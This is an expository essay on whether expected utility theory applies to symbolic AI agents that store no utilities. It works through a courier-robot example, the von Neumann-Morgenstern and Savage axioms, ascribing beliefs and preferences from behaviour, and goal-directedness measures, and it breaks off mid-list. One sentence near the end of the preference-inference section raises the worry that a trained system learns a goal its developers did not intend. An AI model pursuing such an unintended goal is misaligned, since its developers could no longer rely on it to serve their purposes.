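# Applying expected utility theory to AI systems that do not represent utilities

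## What expected utility theory needs and what a symbolic agent contains

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, used by economists, philosophers and computer scientists. To evaluate an action, one gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility (a number that is higher for better outcomes), multiplies the two, and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. On this account, a rational agent takes an action with the highest expected utility.

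Buchak's *Decision Theory*, a chapter in the Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy, traces expected utility theory to Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with satisfaction, because an extra coin brings less satisfaction to a rich person than to a poor one. In the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey, then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then Leonard Savage instead started with an agent's preferences between options and derived utilities from them.

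Many AI programs contain no such numbers. A symbolic agent chooses actions by manipulating facts, rules, goals and plans written in a formal language, and typically searches for a sequence of steps that makes a goal true. Language models contain trained weights, but they have no table of utilities either. Whether the theory applies to these systems depends on which of its inputs they lack and on what "applies" means.

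### States, acts and outcomes

Savage's version of the theory, published in 1954, has three ingredients. A state is a way the world may be, which the agent does not control. An outcome is a result that the agent cares about. An act is a function that gives an outcome for each state. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of the state, and u(*a*(*s*)) is the utility of the outcome that the act produces in it.

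Suppose a courier robot has one parcel to deliver and two possible routes. The short route gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.9 and otherwise strands the robot. The long route always gets it there late.

| | Short route clear (probability 0.9) | Short route blocked (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | on time | stranded |
| Take the long route | late | late |

Let "on time" have utility 1 and "stranded" utility 0. The short route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the long route's expected utility is the utility of "late". The short route is therefore better if "late" has a utility below 0.9, the long route is better if it is above 0.9, and they tie at exactly 0.9. An owner who ships spare parts to a warehouse might give "late" a utility of 0.95 and should send the robot the long way. An owner who delivers hot lunches might give it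 0.3, which makes the short route much better. Both owners agree that on time is better than late and late is better than stranded. That ranking is ordinal information, which gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them.

Ordinal numbers cannot support the averaging that the formula requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles, each with two equally likely prizes. The first gamble's prizes are numbered 2 and 4, and the second's are numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble ranks higher. The formula therefore needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful.

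Ramsey and later von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure the gaps. The courier's owner chooses between a certain late delivery and a gamble that ends on time with probability *p* and stranded otherwise. The value of *p* at which the owner is indifferent is the utility of "late" on the scale from 0 to 1. The short route is a gamble of this form, with *p* at 0.9, so for a single trip the measurement only restates the problem. It becomes useful when the odds change, because the owner doesn't have to be asked again. An owner who is indifferent at 0.8 should use the short route whenever its chance of success is above 0.8.

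### The axioms and the theorems

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern justified evaluating gambles by their average utility with four conditions on preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Completeness requires that the agent rank at least one of any two lotteries as no worse than the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery over the better and worse outcomes is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

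By their representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. The function is unique once a zero and a unit are chosen, as with "stranded" and "on time" above.

Savage's theorem does not assume known probabilities. It derives a unique probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes from six axioms about preferences between acts. For example, if a person would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and cares only about the prize, that person must think heads more likely. The theorem requires a very large set of preferences, because the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform. Even the courier's small table,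 with two states and three outcomes, allows nine acts, and the robot can carry out only two of them. One of the other seven strands the robot when the short route is clear and delivers on time when that route is blocked. The theorem needs far more than nine acts, because its sixth axiom requires events of arbitrarily small probability.

Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements of reason. The best-known counterexample, from the economist Maurice Allais, is to independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Removing the $2,400 that those 66 tickets pay under both options leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the 33% chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both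 choices. If u($0) = 0, the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Two of the other axioms, continuity and completeness, matter more for machines. Continuity rules out absolute prohibitions. If a robot's designer would not accept any risk of it blocking a fire exit, however small, in exchange for any number of punctual deliveries, then no ordinary utility function represents the designer's preferences. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, because a robot at a fork always does something, even if it only stops. If they are judgments about which option is better, an agent may have no judgment about some pairs of options, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational. Transitivity has a more practical defence, the money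 pump argument, in which an agent with intransitive preferences is led to a sure loss through a series of trades it finds acceptable.

Even when an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom, the theorems establish only that they match those of some possible maximiser, though people often credit the theorems with more. They do not show how the agent makes decisions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that does not make it one. In their other example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of Moriarty, but by some quirk he keeps his old preferences and acts on them. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, though they no longer describe anything in his mind.

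One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that the best explanation of why someone's preferences fit the expected utility formula may well be that the person has beliefs and desires with that structure. This argument has some force for humans, because nobody can directly observe how they make decisions, but much less for a symbolic agent, whose program can be inspected.

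### What a symbolic agent holds instead

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents that researchers still disagree on what counts as an agent, but the symbolic kind has a fairly settled description. A symbolic agent, which Lassiter and Bent call deliberative, has an internal, symbolic model of its surroundings and decides by logical or near-logical reasoning over that model. The approach rests on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that a system which manipulates physical symbols has what general intelligence requires. Reactive agents have no such model and follow rules that tie a condition directly to an action. Hybrid agents combine the two designs. Lassiter and Bent also report two old difficulties with the deliberative design: translating the world into symbols accurately and in time, and representing real processes in a form that the agent can reason with.

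Suppose an engineer gives the courier a memory that holds facts ("the robot is at the depot", "two roads lead to the customer") and descriptions of actions, each stating when the action is possible and what it changes. The courier also has a goal, "parcel delivered", and may have a rule, such as "recharge before leaving if the battery is low". A planning program uses all of these to assemble a plan to load the parcel, drive, and hand it over.

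In *How to decide what to do?*, Dastani, Hulstijn and Torre (2004) compare designs of this sort with decision theory and find the same broad parts in both: a representation of information, a representation of motivation, a set of alternatives and a way of deciding. But when the parts are compared one by one, the courier has less than decision theory requires.

| Input of the theory | Nearest thing in the courier | What is missing |
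|---|---|---|
| Acts | Plans, which the planner builds as it searches | A list of the alternatives to compare |
| States and their probabilities | Facts that the robot takes to be true | How likely the short route is to be clear |
| Outcomes | "Parcel delivered", true or false | The difference between on time and late |
| Utilities | The goal | The worth of "late" on the scale from "stranded" to "on time" |
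| Choosing the highest expected utility | Finding a plan that achieves the goal | A comparison of plans that both may achieve it |

The goal "parcel delivered" is true whether the parcel arrives on time or late. Goals provide only a crude distinction, according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). In a well-formed decision problem, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, every outcome must be detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about for its own sake. "Parcel delivered" does not meet this condition if lateness matters.

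One could convert the goal into numbers by giving 1 to every outcome that satisfies it and 0 to the rest. Then "late" is worth 1, and the long route scores 1 against the short route's 0.9. But this conversion adds the assumption that arriving late is no worse than arriving on time, which the owner of the hot lunch would reject. The planner's search method can also add an unstated preference. A planner that accepts only plans certain to succeed will return the long route, while one that returns the quickest plan with any chance of success will return the short route. Both programs have the same goal, so the difference must come from the search.

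### Three meanings of "applies"

Someone who asks whether expected utility theory applies to the courier robot may mean whether the robot computes with utilities, whether utilities can describe its behaviour, or whether we should use utilities to judge that behaviour. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether a robot *computes* expected utility depends on what its program does, and some robots do compute it. In a textbook example from *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a delivery robot must choose between a short route with a risk of accident and a long route that is slower but safer, and must also decide whether to wear protective pads that add weight. An earlier edition's version, *9.2 One-Off Decisions*, puts the chance of an accident at 0.2 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one. It assigns a utility to each of the eight combinations of route, pads and accident. On the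 short route, an accident has a utility of 35 with pads and 3 without, and a safe trip has a utility of 95 with pads and 100 without. The expected utility of the short route is then 83 with pads and 80.6 without, and that of the long route is 74.55 with pads and 79.2 without, so the robot wears the pads and takes the short route. If the accident risk on the short route were 0.1, it should take that route without pads (90.3 against 89). If the risk were 0.3, it should take the long route without pads, because the short route with pads would score only 77. The calculation uses ten numbers, and the courier's program contains none of them.

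Expected utility theory can *describe* a machine that doesn't compute expected utilities. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox view is that the theory is a way to assess what decision procedures produce, not a procedure itself, and that rational agents only act as if they maximised expected utility. For example, a courier with the single rule "always take the long route" computes nothing, yet between these two routes its choices match those of a maximiser for whom "late" is worth 0.9 or more. It is debatable how useful such an as-if description is. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) treats it as an active research question what an AI agent's goals and beliefs are, and how much of them we can recover from its behaviour.

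*Judging* an agent requires a standard. Some AI textbooks build the standard into their definition of rationality. *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, for example, defines an agent as rational if it obeys the preference axioms, then leaves readers to decide whether this matches their own idea of rationality. For an agent without utilities, the standard is ambiguous, and Buchak distinguishes two readings. "Maximise expected utility" can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", which presupposes that the agent has one. Or it can mean "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise", which amounts to obeying the axioms. The rule-bound courier has no utility function of its own, so the first reading gives no standard for judging it, and on these two routes it trivially satisfies the second, weaker demand. That leaves judging it by somebody else's utilities,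 most naturally the owner's. If the owner assigns "late" a utility of 0.5, the courier loses 0.4 of the owner's expected utility on every trip.

The answers can therefore differ for the same agent. The rule-bound courier does not compute expected utilities, though its behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility, and it serves one owner well and another badly. The textbook robot computes expected utilities correctly, but it will still choose the wrong route if its table lists the accident risk on the short route as 0.2 when the true risk is 0.3.

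Buchak sorts the uses of decision theory a little differently, into normative, interpretive (making sense of a person's actions by attributing beliefs and desires to them) and descriptive (predicting what people do, which is largely the work of psychologists). Here, the interpretive and descriptive uses both count as describing. Computing is a separate category because one can inspect a program to see what it computes.

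### What the theory does not supply

In a 1999 review of efforts to automate decision making, Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason found that the classical theory left out much of the work of making decisions. In their main example, a client tells a financial planner, "I want to retire at age 60." The planner sketches what that would involve, and the client dislikes every version. The age of 60 turns out to be arbitrary, and the reasons for keeping a salary are stronger than the reasons for leaving. The client decides to do nothing for at least five years. Neither person mentions a probability or a utility. Doyle and Thomason argued that expected utility theory has no formal way to express the client's opening goal, and that neither the theory nor the AI planning systems of the day allowed for being unsure of a goal or revising it on reasonable grounds.

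Their more general complaint is that the theory does not cover setting up the decision problem. It takes the actions as given and leaves the choice of outcomes to a human analyst, who interviews the client, then drafts and redrafts a model. A spacecraft or a housecleaning robot has no analyst, so it has to set up its own decision problems, in situations its designers did not foresee. People could tell it what they like, but they mostly state general preferences ("I'd rather eat Italian than Chinese tonight"), and the classical formalism has no convenient way to represent a preference between whole classes of outcomes. It also offers little help with people who dislike putting numbers on trade-offs or who contradict themselves, or with explaining a decision in terms the system's owner would follow.

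Doyle and Thomason did not conclude that AI should drop the theory. They thought some of these gaps were unsolved problems of knowledge representation that any approach would face, and others were weaknesses of numerical methods rather than of the theory itself. They also conceded that purely qualitative information will not settle the trade-offs in most practical decisions. For example, the courier robot's owner can add "sooner is better" to the goal, which ranks "on time" above "late", but this does not determine whether the value of "late" is above or below 0.9.

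Most of the diagnosis concerns what a designer would have to put into the machine for it to compute expected utilities, and who would have to provide it. A robot that lacks all of this may still behave in ways that a utility function describes. Revised goals are a broader problem because they also affect how we judge a choice. Working five more years is a failure by the goals the client had on entering the planner's office, but the right choice by the goals the client had on leaving.

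## Inferring preferences from an agent's behaviour

If a robot's program contains no utilities, anyone who wants to describe the robot as a utility maximiser has to infer them from something else, most obviously what the robot does. According to one long-standing proposal, an agent has whatever beliefs and preferences best account for its actions, whether or not anything inside it resembles a belief or a preference.

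### Beliefs and goals for thermostats

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued for this view of machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example was a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but the same description fits thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, and it helps people find faults. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed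 that the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, so neither thermostat was mistaken.

McCarthy thought such descriptions were worthwhile even when a program's full listing is available, because a simulation might run a billion times too slowly and the program's current state often can't be observed directly.

McCarthy judged a set of ascribed beliefs as a whole. A good set is fairly consistent, changes sensibly as information comes in, and makes the machine's behaviour somewhat rational, in that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. He also preferred sets with fewer beliefs, which means ascribing none to a stone. He did not expect these loose criteria to leave much choice between sets. He compared ascription to breaking a cipher, where the solver can't prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is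 very short.

Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed a law of behaviour for such descriptions. He argued that there is a level above the program at which an agent has only a body, knowledge and goals. Under his principle of rationality, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. If the courier robot's goal is "parcel delivered", the robot selects the long route, because it knows that route will get there. If its goal is "parcel delivered on time", the principle does not determine a choice, because neither route is certain to be on time.

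Newell knew decision theorists would extend the principle with expected values, but he thought no extension would settle every choice. He used Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* to explain why. A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and must signal one of them to her lover. An observer could know everything she knows and wants and still be unable to tell which door she chose.

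The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea, the intentional stance. To take this stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he took the knowledge level to be a real feature of those systems, whereas Dennett's stance is something an observer adopts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises Dennett's position as roughly that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. On this view, descriptions of the system only fit it better or worse. This disagreement matters when two descriptions fit equally well, because an observer who only wants predictions can use either, while a realist has to explain which one is true.

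### Solving for the unknowns

*Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) treats an agent's beliefs, preferences and decision strategy as unknowns to be solved for. The constraints are the agent's observed actions and whatever the observer already knows about the agent. A solution is a model of the agent, meaning any choice of beliefs, preferences and strategy under which the agent should have acted as it did.

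Brafman and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, work through an example. A robot has to find a can that stands in one of three places, A, B or C, and it can recognise the can from two metres away. The model has these parts:

- **Possible worlds.** The robot's internal state, which includes its position and whether it has seen the can, rules out some ways the world may be. Before it sees the can, three worlds remain possible.
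- **Beliefs.** These are the possible worlds that the robot takes into account. They form a set, with no probabilities attached.
- **Utilities.** Each future course of events gets a number. In the example, the number is 30 minus the length of the trip in metres.
- **Perceived outcomes.** Each plan gets a list of utilities, one for every world in the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot believes that the can is at A or B. Driving 11 metres to A and then, if necessary, 4 metres on to B scores 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B.
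- **Decision criterion.** This rule picks the best list. For example, maximin picks the list whose lowest number is highest, while another rule picks the list with the highest average.

Brafman and Tennenholtz then assume that the agent always follows a plan that its decision criterion ranks best, which they call the agency hypothesis. They fix the utilities and the criterion, and search for beliefs that fit the observed path. Suppose the robot sets off on a course towards A and B. If it had believed the can was in one particular place, it would have driven straight there. If it had believed the can was at B or C, it would have steered towards those two, and if it had considered all three places possible, it would have kept to the middle. The belief that fits its path is therefore that the can is at A or B. The model also predicts that the robot will stay on its course until it is close enough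 to see which of the two places holds the can, and will turn right if the can is at B.

That prediction requires a rule for how beliefs change. In the 1995 model, an agent that learns something keeps every believed world that is consistent with what it learned, and starts afresh only if none is left. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because Brafman and Tennenholtz prove, for agents with perfect memory and under some further conditions, that if an observer can ascribe beliefs at the start and at each fresh start, then beliefs that follow the rule will fit the agent throughout.

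Some behaviour has no model. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) characterised a class of "goal-seeking" agents to address when an entity can be treated as having beliefs, and the 1997 paper gives conditions under which a model exists for that class. Lang (2004), in *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, takes goal-seeking agents to be those with all-or-nothing preferences, like the courier's "parcel delivered". Suppose the courier stays in the depot all day. If both roads might be blocked, an observer can say it believes they are. But if the long road is certainly open, driving along it scores 1 in every possible world and staying put scores 0, so no beliefs make staying put the best plan and the behaviour has no model.

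Often, more than one model fits an agent's behaviour. The 1997 paper offers two criteria for choosing between models and shows when they lead to a unique choice. The 1995 algorithm returns the most general beliefs that fit, which are the ones that involve the fewest assumptions. For example, suppose that either road might be blocked and a maximin courier stays at the depot. The courier could believe that both roads are blocked, but the algorithm returns the more general belief that every state of the roads is possible. That belief also explains why the courier stays, because each road is blocked in the worst case.

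### A utility function for any behaviour

The example of the robot searching for the can works because Brafman and Tennenholtz fix the robot's utilities before solving for its beliefs. If the utilities are also unknown and may depend on anything, every behaviour fits some model.

The construction is short. Take any policy π that gives a definite action for each situation, and call a complete record of situations and actions a history. For each history *h*, let

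U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π gives, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can get more. So π maximises expected utility for any probabilities. Ranking lotteries over histories by their expected U also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

The construction fits the courier that always takes the long route, a robot that drives in circles, and a robot that tips every parcel into a river. It even fits a stone, whose policy is to do nothing. If this sort of utility function counts, any possible behaviour is that of a utility maximiser, so we can't infer from this description that a system plans ahead or cares about results.

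Newell had rejected a similar move in a footnote. He granted that one can build formal systems that always determine the agent's choice, but observed that they do so by assuming the agent has a complete set of preferences that directly specify every choice. Such systems don't use what the agent knows about its task to connect its actions to its goals, and making that connection was the purpose of modelling the agent. His objection suggests that a useful model has to derive the actions from something other than a list of them.

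### Replies to the triviality objection

One reply is to restrict what utilities may depend on. Suppose the courier's utilities may depend only on whether the parcel is on time, late or stranded. Then "1 for taking the long route" is no longer available, and the always-long courier is much harder to fit. On a day when the short route is certainly clear, the courier takes the long one and arrives late, so late must be at least as good as on time. On another day, roadworks make the short route late, and the long route gets there on time. The courier takes the long route again, so on time must be at least as good as late. On a third day, the long route is flooded and certain to strand the courier, which takes it anyway, so stranded must be at least as good as arriving. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number still fits, as it fits any behaviour, but requiring the agent to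 strictly prefer some outcome to another would exclude it.

The restriction is hard to justify. An owner may reasonably want the robot to use quiet streets, and some designers may even care which program it runs. Requiring utilities to depend on states rather than histories is also not enough. If the robot's state includes a log of its trips, a function of the state can still depend on whether every trip took the long route. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a related result for agents with perfect memory. If their model fits such an agent with utilities over whole futures, the observer can replace these with utilities over single states, and the agent's observed actions will still be optimal under the model.

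A second reply is to require a simple explanation of the behaviour. This helps little with the courier that always takes the long route, because "1 for taking the long route" is about as short as "late is worth 0.95". It appears to help more with a courier that plans its way to a thousand addresses. A table of every turn would be enormous, while the goal "parcel delivered" and a map of the town are enough to generate all of those turns.

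Xu and Rivera turn a version of this idea into a measurement. They compare how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies: picking a policy at random, and picking a reward function at random and then taking a near-optimal policy for it. The higher the ratio of the second likelihood to the first, the more goal-directed the policy. In a stricter version, the reward is sparse, meaning that only a few states or transitions carry any reward.

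For the courier's single choice between two routes, the ratio is 1. If the utilities of the three outcomes are drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, each route has the higher expected utility half the time, which matches a coin toss. One choice is too little behaviour for the measure to be useful. Suppose the robot may start from any of ten depots, each with one road to the customer and one to its own dead end. A random policy leads to the customer from all ten depots with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Now suppose a reward is placed on one of the eleven destinations at random, and the robot follows an optimal policy, tossing a coin wherever both roads are equally good. The probability that its policy leads to the customer from all ten depots is then 1 in 11, so the ratio is about 93. A policy that leads to the customer from five depots and to dead ends from the other five has a ratio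 of about 0.9.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small Markov decision processes (models of sequential choice with states, actions and rewards), each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for an optimal policy and gave the other half random policies, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. The most predictive feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies that scored as goal-directed were less likely to do this and tended to reach states with more ways out. Earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which Xu and Rivera describe, estimated the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", but only in small grid worlds. Both methods treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and behaviour can be evidence against it. The scores depend on which rewards the researcher considers likely beforehand.

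The third reply is to require that a model predict new cases, which I think is the most useful test for an engineer. Suppose the owner has watched a courier robot take the long route on fifty days when the short route had a 0.9 chance of being clear. A model in which "late" is worth 0.95 predicts that the robot will switch to the short route when that chance rises to 0.99. A robot that computes expected utilities with this value will switch, but one that always takes the long route won't, so a single trip can refute the model. The utility function over histories predicts nothing about that trip, because nobody can say which history gets the 1 until the robot has chosen. Researchers can apply the same test to utilities they fit to language models' answers.

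Even this test shows only how the robot behaves. A robot with the fixed rule "take the short route if its chance of being clear is above 0.95" would also pass, without computing any expected utility. The owner could distinguish it from a robot that does compute expected utility by changing the stakes, for example by sending a parcel for which lateness is worse, if the robot has information about the parcel.

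### Different models of the same choices

Predicting an agent's choices well isn't enough to determine what it wants, because the observer has to assume a decision rule to infer utilities. In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) prove that any pattern of choices that fits maximin also fits minmax regret and competitive ratio. Minmax regret minimises the largest possible gap between what the agent gets and the best it could have got. Competitive ratio uses the ratio between those two amounts instead of the gap. The three rules generally require different utilities to represent the same choices.

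Much depends on the rule in the courier example. Again let "on time" be worth 1 and "stranded" 0, and suppose the robot takes the long route without knowing whether the short one is clear.

| Decision rule that the observer assumes | What "late" must then be worth |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 or more |
| Minmax regret | 0.5 or more |
| Expected utility, with a 0.5 chance that the short route is clear | 0.5 or more |
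| Expected utility, with a 0.9 chance that the short route is clear | 0.9 or more |

The last two rows also show that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choice. A robot that takes the long route may not mind being late, or it may be pessimistic about the short route.

Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that a utility is meaningless without a specified decision criterion. In their example, one action yields 1 in each of a hundred states, and another yields 1,000 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last. Maximin selects the first action, which looks absurd if the numbers are dollars. The selection makes sense if the numbers are utilities that an observer has ascribed to a maximin agent based on its choices, because the observer picked the numbers to make those choices rank best under maximin.

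The philosopher Lyle Zynda applied a similar argument to beliefs in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Suppose that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so that we can describe it as maximising expected utility with a probability function P and a utility function u. Zynda defines another measure of belief,

b(*s*) = 9 × P(*s*) + 1,

which runs from 1 to 10. He pairs it with a different decision rule: choose the act with the highest sum of (b(*s*) − 1) × u, where u is the utility of the act's outcome in state *s*. Since b(*s*) − 1 is 9 × P(*s*), this sum is always nine times the expected utility, and the two descriptions agree on every choice. For the courier, the degree of belief that the short route is clear becomes 9.1 and the degree of belief that it is blocked becomes 1.9. If "late" is worth 0.95, the short route scores 8.1 and the long route 8.55,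 so the long route wins, as it did with 0.9 against 0.95.

But b is not just a probability function on another scale, because its values don't add up as probabilities do. The robot is certain that the short route is either clear or blocked, and certainty has a b of 10, but the b values of the two possibilities, 9.1 and 1.9, add up to 11. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only if we have already decided to describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Zynda's argument therefore counts against realists who believe that an agent's preferences alone can show that its degrees of belief are probabilities. They need further evidence, which they may be able to get for a symbolic agent by reading its program to see whether it stores a 0.9.

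Inference is harder still when the agent can make mistakes, because the conclusions an observer draws from a move depend on how competent the observer thinks the agent is. Lang studies an observer who watches an agent move through a network of places and tries to infer its destination. The agent starts at A and moves to F. It could have reached E in two moves through C, whereas going through F without turning back takes five. If the observer assumes that the agent always finds the shortest plan, E can't be its goal. E remains possible if the observer assumes only that the agent avoids plans with superfluous steps, because the agent couldn't leave out any step of the five-move route.

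Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. For the always-long courier, at least three pairs fit:

- a perfectly rational planner with a reward for taking the long route;
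- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing by its own standards, with a penalty for taking the long route;
- a planner that outputs "take the long route" whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything.

These pairs produce the same action in every situation, so no further observation can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring the simplest pair, meaning the one described by the shortest program, does not help identify the true one. A description of a planner and reward also describes the policy they generate, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The three pairs above add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic account of a person with particular tastes and biases is likely to be longer.

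This weakens the appeal to simplicity for the courier that plans routes to a thousand addresses. The goal "parcel delivered" and a map are shorter to describe than a table of turns, but a planner that ignores its reward could contain the same goal and map. Xu and Rivera's ratio avoids this problem because they assume near-optimal planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and that these assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They were writing about human preferences, but the proof applies to any policy. Brafman and Tennenholtz had already made an assumption of this kind for machines, on the grounds that people design machines for a purpose. That is reasonable for a courier whose engineer wrote down the goal, and it makes the anti-rational reading implausible. It helps less with a system that acquired its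 behaviour through training, because of the worry Xu and Rivera describe, that the system has learned a goal its developers did not intend.

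## Building states and outcomes from the agent's own language

An observer who describes the courier robot in Savage's terms has to supply the states and outcomes, because the robot has only actions it can carry out and tests it can run, such as checking whether the radio reports the short route clear. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) instead construct the states and outcomes, along with probabilities and utilities, from an agent's preferences between programs in a simple language.

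They note that most real options come without states. "Buy 100 shares of IBM" is an instruction, and investors invent the states themselves when they ask in what circumstances buying would turn out better than not buying. Starting from instructions also removes an ambiguity from experiments. A researcher who gives people a word problem and finds that they violate expected utility theory can't tell whether they reject the theory or picture different states and outcomes from the researcher's. The researcher can observe preferences between instructions without assuming that people picture the same states and outcomes.

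### Programs and the cancellation axiom

The language has primitive tests, which are yes-or-no questions, and primitive programs, which are actions with no internal structure. "Not" and "and" combine tests into longer tests. If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are programs, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a program, so such programs can be nested. The agent also has a theory, which is a set of tests it takes to be true whatever happens.

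An atom is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests, so *n* tests give 2ⁿ atoms, minus any that contradict the agent's theory. In a given atom, even a long nested program reduces to a single primitive program. Two programs that reduce to the same primitive program in every atom differ only in wording.

The main axiom is cancellation. It applies to two lists of programs, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, that run the same primitives the same number of times in every atom. If each *a*ᵢ is at least as good as *b*ᵢ for every pair but the last, then *b*ₙ must be at least as good as *a*ₙ. Since the lists contain the same things overall, one of them can't be better in every comparison.

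Suppose the courier prefers "if clear then short route else long route" to "long route". The first list has the preferred option followed by "if clear then long route else short route". The other has "long route" followed by "short route". Whether or not the road is clear, each list gives each route once, so the courier must regard "short route" as at least as good as "if clear then long route else short route". If it favours the short route on clear days, that preference can't depend on what it would do on other days.

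Cancellation implies transitivity and indifference between programs that differ only in wording, but it is stronger than the two combined. Suppose a courier company offers express, standard and economy service, and its robot can test only whether today is a weekday. The robot would rather run express on weekdays and standard at weekends than the reverse, and would rather run standard on weekdays and economy at weekends than the reverse. Each upgrade therefore matters at least as much on weekdays as at weekends, and cancellation requires express on weekdays and economy at weekends to be at least as good as the reverse. Blume and colleagues construct a ranking that violates this requirement even though it is transitive and what happens in one state never affects preferences about another.

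Their other axioms depend on what the language contains and how much the observer wants to derive.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A1, completeness | The agent ranks every pair of programs | One probability function and one utility function, instead of a set of them |
| A2, cancellation | As above | Numbers whose sum over the atoms ranks the programs |
| A3, closure | A preference that holds all along a converging series of programs also holds at its limit | Continuity, for programs that may toss coins |
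| A4, best and worst | One given outcome is at least as good as every primitive program, and another at least as bad, whichever relevant test is true | The two ends of a utility scale |
| A5, state independence | The ranking of given outcomes is the same whichever relevant test is true | Utilities that don't vary with the state |
| A6, complete outcomes | The agent ranks every pair of given outcomes | A single utility function over those outcomes |

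A4 to A6 matter only when some outcomes, such as sums of money, are fixed in advance. Blume and colleagues have a theorem for that case only for languages with coin tosses, and it requires A5 and A6 to hold for random mixtures of outcomes too. When the language has no coin tosses and no outcomes are fixed in advance, a complete preference relation has an expected utility representation if and only if it satisfies cancellation (A2). Incomplete preferences require a stronger version of cancellation, in which the last pair may appear several times.

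Incomplete preferences also require more states. Suppose a robot has no tests and can't compare its two primitive programs. There is then only one atom, and if that atom were the only state, a single utility function would rank the two programs. Blume and colleagues therefore pair each atom with each way of completing the agent's preferences, which represents indecision as uncertainty about what the agent prefers.

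### Two tests and two routes

Give the courier two tests, whether the short route is clear and whether the parcel is a hot lunch, and two primitive programs, the short route and the long route. There are four atoms, and 2⁴ = 16 programs that differ in more than wording. Suppose the robot stores no numbers, only four rules in order of priority:

1. If the route is clear and the parcel is a lunch, take the short route.
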